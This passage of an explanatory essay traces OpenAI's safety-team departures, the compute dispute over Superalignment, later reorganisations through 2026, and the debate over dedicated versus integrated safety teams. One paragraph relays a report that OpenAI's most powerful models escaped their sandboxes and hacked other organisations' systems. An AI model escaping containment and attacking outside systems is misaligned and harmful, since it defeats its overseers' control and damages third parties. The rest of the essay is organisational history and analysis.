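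The one-sided contracts were worse for employees but easier to undo, because OpenAI had nothing to gain by defending them once journalists had described them. A mutual agreement between two companies looks respectable and gives each side a reason to keep quiet. The detailed accounts of the 2020 split took more than five years to appear.

### Outside scrutiny

Few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI when Amodei left, and the first newspaper account of the split came out about five months later. By May 2024, OpenAI was one of the best-known companies in the world. Leike resigned during a dispute over whether the company had imitated the actress Scarlett Johansson's voice, which OpenAI denied doing. Kahn's article on the computing power came out four days after Leike's thread.

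Scrutiny of OpenAI continued long after the departures. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them comment on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Their brief accused OpenAI of abandoning the mission that had attracted them, according to Fortune (2025). Two months later, two nonprofit watchdogs published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of concerns about the company's leadership and safety culture. Nolan (2025) reports that the collection drew on legal documents, news coverage and insiders' accounts. Much of its evidence was therefore already public, so it should not count as separate confirmation of the same stories.

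Under outside pressure, OpenAI changed the contracts within about a week. The pressure had much less effect on how the company allocated computing power. Outsiders can read a leaked contract and see what is wrong with it, but only people inside OpenAI know who is using its chips.

### How OpenAI responded

John Schulman succeeded Leike in 2024, according to The Decoder. Schulman was a sensible choice because, as a co-founder, he had the rank that Leike had lacked in 2021. But he did not inherit a team like Leike's, because OpenAI was moving the team's members to other research groups. He left in August, about three months after taking over.

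Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike in a long post, writing that they were not sure when OpenAI's new models would reach its safety bar and that it was "ok if that pushes out release timelines". They wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this as a shift from theoretical work on how to make much more powerful models safe to testing the models OpenAI was developing.

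This changed the research as well as the organisation chart. Leike and Sutskever had founded Superalignment because they expected current methods to fail on much smarter systems. Testing each new model thoroughly is useful because it examines a real system, but it may reveal little about a problem that appears only when people can no longer judge the model's work. The alignment team kept working on the question Christiano had left it after the first departures, but after the 2024 departures no single team at OpenAI had that question as its main job.

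In May, OpenAI also created a board-level Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical decisions for all its projects. In August, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI security, joined the board. A committee of directors can ask difficult questions about a launch, which OpenAI's alignment researchers had limited power to do. But it can't do their research, and it still depends on staff to report problems.

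The contrast with 2021 applies mainly to alignment. After the first departures, OpenAI let Chris Olah's interpretability group dissolve and divided the old policy jobs among several people. Murati took charge of both safety and products. So OpenAI was already combining safety with its other work at executive level in 2020. The dedicated alignment team was the exception until OpenAI gave it up in 2024.

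The research continued after the team closed. Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work. The interpretability researchers, for example, kept working for years. They needed access to OpenAI's models but not a separate department.

### The reorganisations of 2024 to 2026

In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI set up another dedicated team, Mission Alignment, under Joshua Achiam. It took on some projects from Brundage's AGI Readiness team. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026, after 16 months, and made Achiam its "chief futurist", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The team was Superalignment's successor, as the article calls it, only in a loose sense, because part of its work came from a policy group and Superalignment's members had moved to other research teams months before it existed.

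A larger change followed in July 2026. Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving while OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Heidecke had joined as a safety analyst in 2021, when OpenAI was rebuilding its staff, and had run safety systems since 2024. His teams worked on aligning models and testing them for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head, reporting to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* adds that OpenAI still had a separate head of preparedness, hired earlier that year to deal with severe risks.

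Glaese was already a vice president of research and head of alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*. This makes the merger harder to interpret. Safety teams lost a separate line of command, which worries critics, but they now answered to someone who had come from alignment. The company had added safety to her existing job, giving her more formal power than Leike ever had at OpenAI.

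Others left at about the same time. Achiam resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke, according to Gizmodo. Sandhini Agarwal, who had stayed after the 2020 split and later led safety teams, left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August, after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) places these exits within a much wider turnover as the company prepared to go public, which also included its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer. One of Axios' sources described the wider changes as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That may be true of some of the commercial executives, but the source did not single out the safety staff.

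Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when the company learned that those models had escaped their sandboxes (closed test environments) and hacked other organisations' systems. Nobody has shown that the reorganisation caused those failures, but it would have made it harder to know whose job it was to respond.

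Dissent over OpenAI's strategy of speed continued after Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, although Axios had thought it at least as likely as not that their exits were "the last gasp of dissent". Its guess was reasonable, since people who strongly disagree with a strategy tend to leave and the rest tend to accept it. Brundage, Agarwal and Heidecke all stayed through that month's events and left later, though not all of them in protest. David Robinson clearly did leave in protest. In his October 2026 essay he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

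### OpenAI's case for spreading out safety work

OpenAI has defended integrating safety work with research in much the same way since December 2020. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in July 2026 that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development, with an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A separate safety department may see a model only when it is nearly finished. By then the company has spent the money and promised the product, so a serious objection is hard to act on. Someone who works with the researchers during training can propose a fix while it is still easy to make.

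A spokesperson gave another reason, which IT之家 (ITHome) relays from Business Insider in *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026). The spokesperson said staff need to understand a model's basic capabilities to make good decisions about safety, and the safety implications to make good decisions about research. This is at least partly true. Leike's own team had learned a lot about reward models by training them for OpenAI's products, and people who never work with the newest systems can easily study the wrong problem.

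Google and Meta have also spread safety staff across their organisations and defended doing so in similar terms. The critics Axios quotes think a dedicated team is the best way to make sure that safety gets enough resources and a say in company decisions. But a dedicated team can have little power if other people control its budget. Superalignment had a famous leader and a public promise of resources, and it still could not get the chips it asked for.

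But the team's existence made the failure visible. OpenAI had named a group and promised it a share of computing power, so the group's members could say that the company had not delivered. When alignment researchers are spread across ten groups, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it spends on their work, and people inside may not know either. A manager under pressure can move a researcher from a long-term safety project to next month's launch without closing a team, so journalists would not notice.

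Integration also works best for safety problems that affect the product. A team about to release a model has good reason to stop it from insulting customers, but much less reason to study how people might supervise a superhuman system in five years. OpenAI could integrate the people who test and fix current models and still keep a separate group, with its own budget, for longer-term problems. It did something close to this between July 2023 and May 2024, when Superalignment existed alongside the teams that worked on ChatGPT, though Superalignment never received the separate budget.

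Chen's memo gives a reason to worry about integrating safety staff as well as a reason to do it. He wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence", and integrated staff have to keep up with that pace. They can influence more decisions but have less time for each. Robinson, whose job was to write safety reports for launches, thought they had too little time.

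### Why the second response was different

OpenAI's growth partly explains why it kept its alignment researchers together in 2021 but dispersed them in 2024. In early 2021 it had only a handful, and dividing them among other teams would have left each working more or less alone, so OpenAI had little choice but to keep them together and hire. By 2024 many other groups already did some alignment work and could absorb 25 more people. This helps explain why OpenAI could disperse the team, but not why it preferred to, since a larger company can also more easily keep a team of 25.

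Commercial pressure explains more. In 2021 and 2022, alignment research cost little and quickly made OpenAI's models more attractive to customers. The Superalignment team wanted a lot of computing power for work on systems that the company could not yet sell. According to Fortune (2024), Altman said in May 2024 that he was willing to burn billions of dollars a year in pursuit of AGI, but he still had to keep raising the money. Chips used for long-term research were unavailable for products that might impress investors.

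But OpenAI was already under that pressure when it made the promise. It announced Superalignment in July 2023, seven months after releasing ChatGPT, when the race over chatbots had begun. If commercial pressure alone explains why OpenAI didn't keep the promise, its leaders either never meant to keep it or underestimated how scarce chips would become. The second seems more likely, because Sutskever was still influential then and had made the project his main research focus.

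The board crisis of November 2023 came between the promise and the breakup. Superalignment lost its strongest advocate, and most of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage then got worse. Kokotajlo said the removal of three directors who cared about AGI safety "sealed the deal" for him, although he admitted that he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes. Amodei's group had left within weeks of losing its argument with Altman, whereas Sutskever's team stayed for six months after he tried to remove Altman as chief executive.

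The crisis had also briefly reopened the 2020 split. Sutskever said in a deposition that, after the directors dismissed Altman, Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about merging with OpenAI. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that the deal could have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Altman's supporters might well have become more suspicious of the safety researchers after that, but there is no direct evidence that they held it against Superalignment. Revenge is an especially poor explanation for Murati's part in the refusals, because she had complained about Altman herself.

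If the sixth source is right that Superalignment was short of chips from the beginning, the crisis can't have been the original cause of the shortage. Most likely, demand for chips was limiting the team's supply by the autumn of 2023, and once Sutskever lost his influence, nobody senior enough was left to do anything about it. With Leike also gone, OpenAI would have had to rebuild the team's leadership and find it computing power at the same time, so dispersing the team was easier.

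Some observers blamed the safety researchers themselves. The Decoder discussed the theory that OpenAI's managers had come to see AGI as further away and were cutting resources accordingly, while the safety team felt misunderstood. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that people who believe in a coming catastrophe push one another towards more extreme views until their employer no longer wants them. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI was giving Leike's job to Schulman, who thought AGI might be fairly close, which fits badly with the first theory. LeCun's theory may describe some groups, but Leike's public demands in May 2024 were mostly for more work on security, monitoring and testing, which OpenAI's leaders also said they wanted.

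Anthropic's existence also made a difference, mainly to how people left. In 2020 a researcher who wanted to work on large models at a company more worried about safety had few places to go, and Amodei's group had to start one. By 2024 anyone who lost patience with OpenAI could apply to Anthropic without finding investors or persuading six colleagues to resign. That makes a steady loss of individuals more likely than a single group exit. Managers can also ignore gradual losses more easily, since no single resignation forces them to rebuild anything.

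Competition from Anthropic may have affected OpenAI's hiring as well. Anthropic barely existed when OpenAI recruited Leike from DeepMind. In 2024, an alignment researcher of similar standing could compare offers from both companies, and would have known that Leike had just joined Anthropic.
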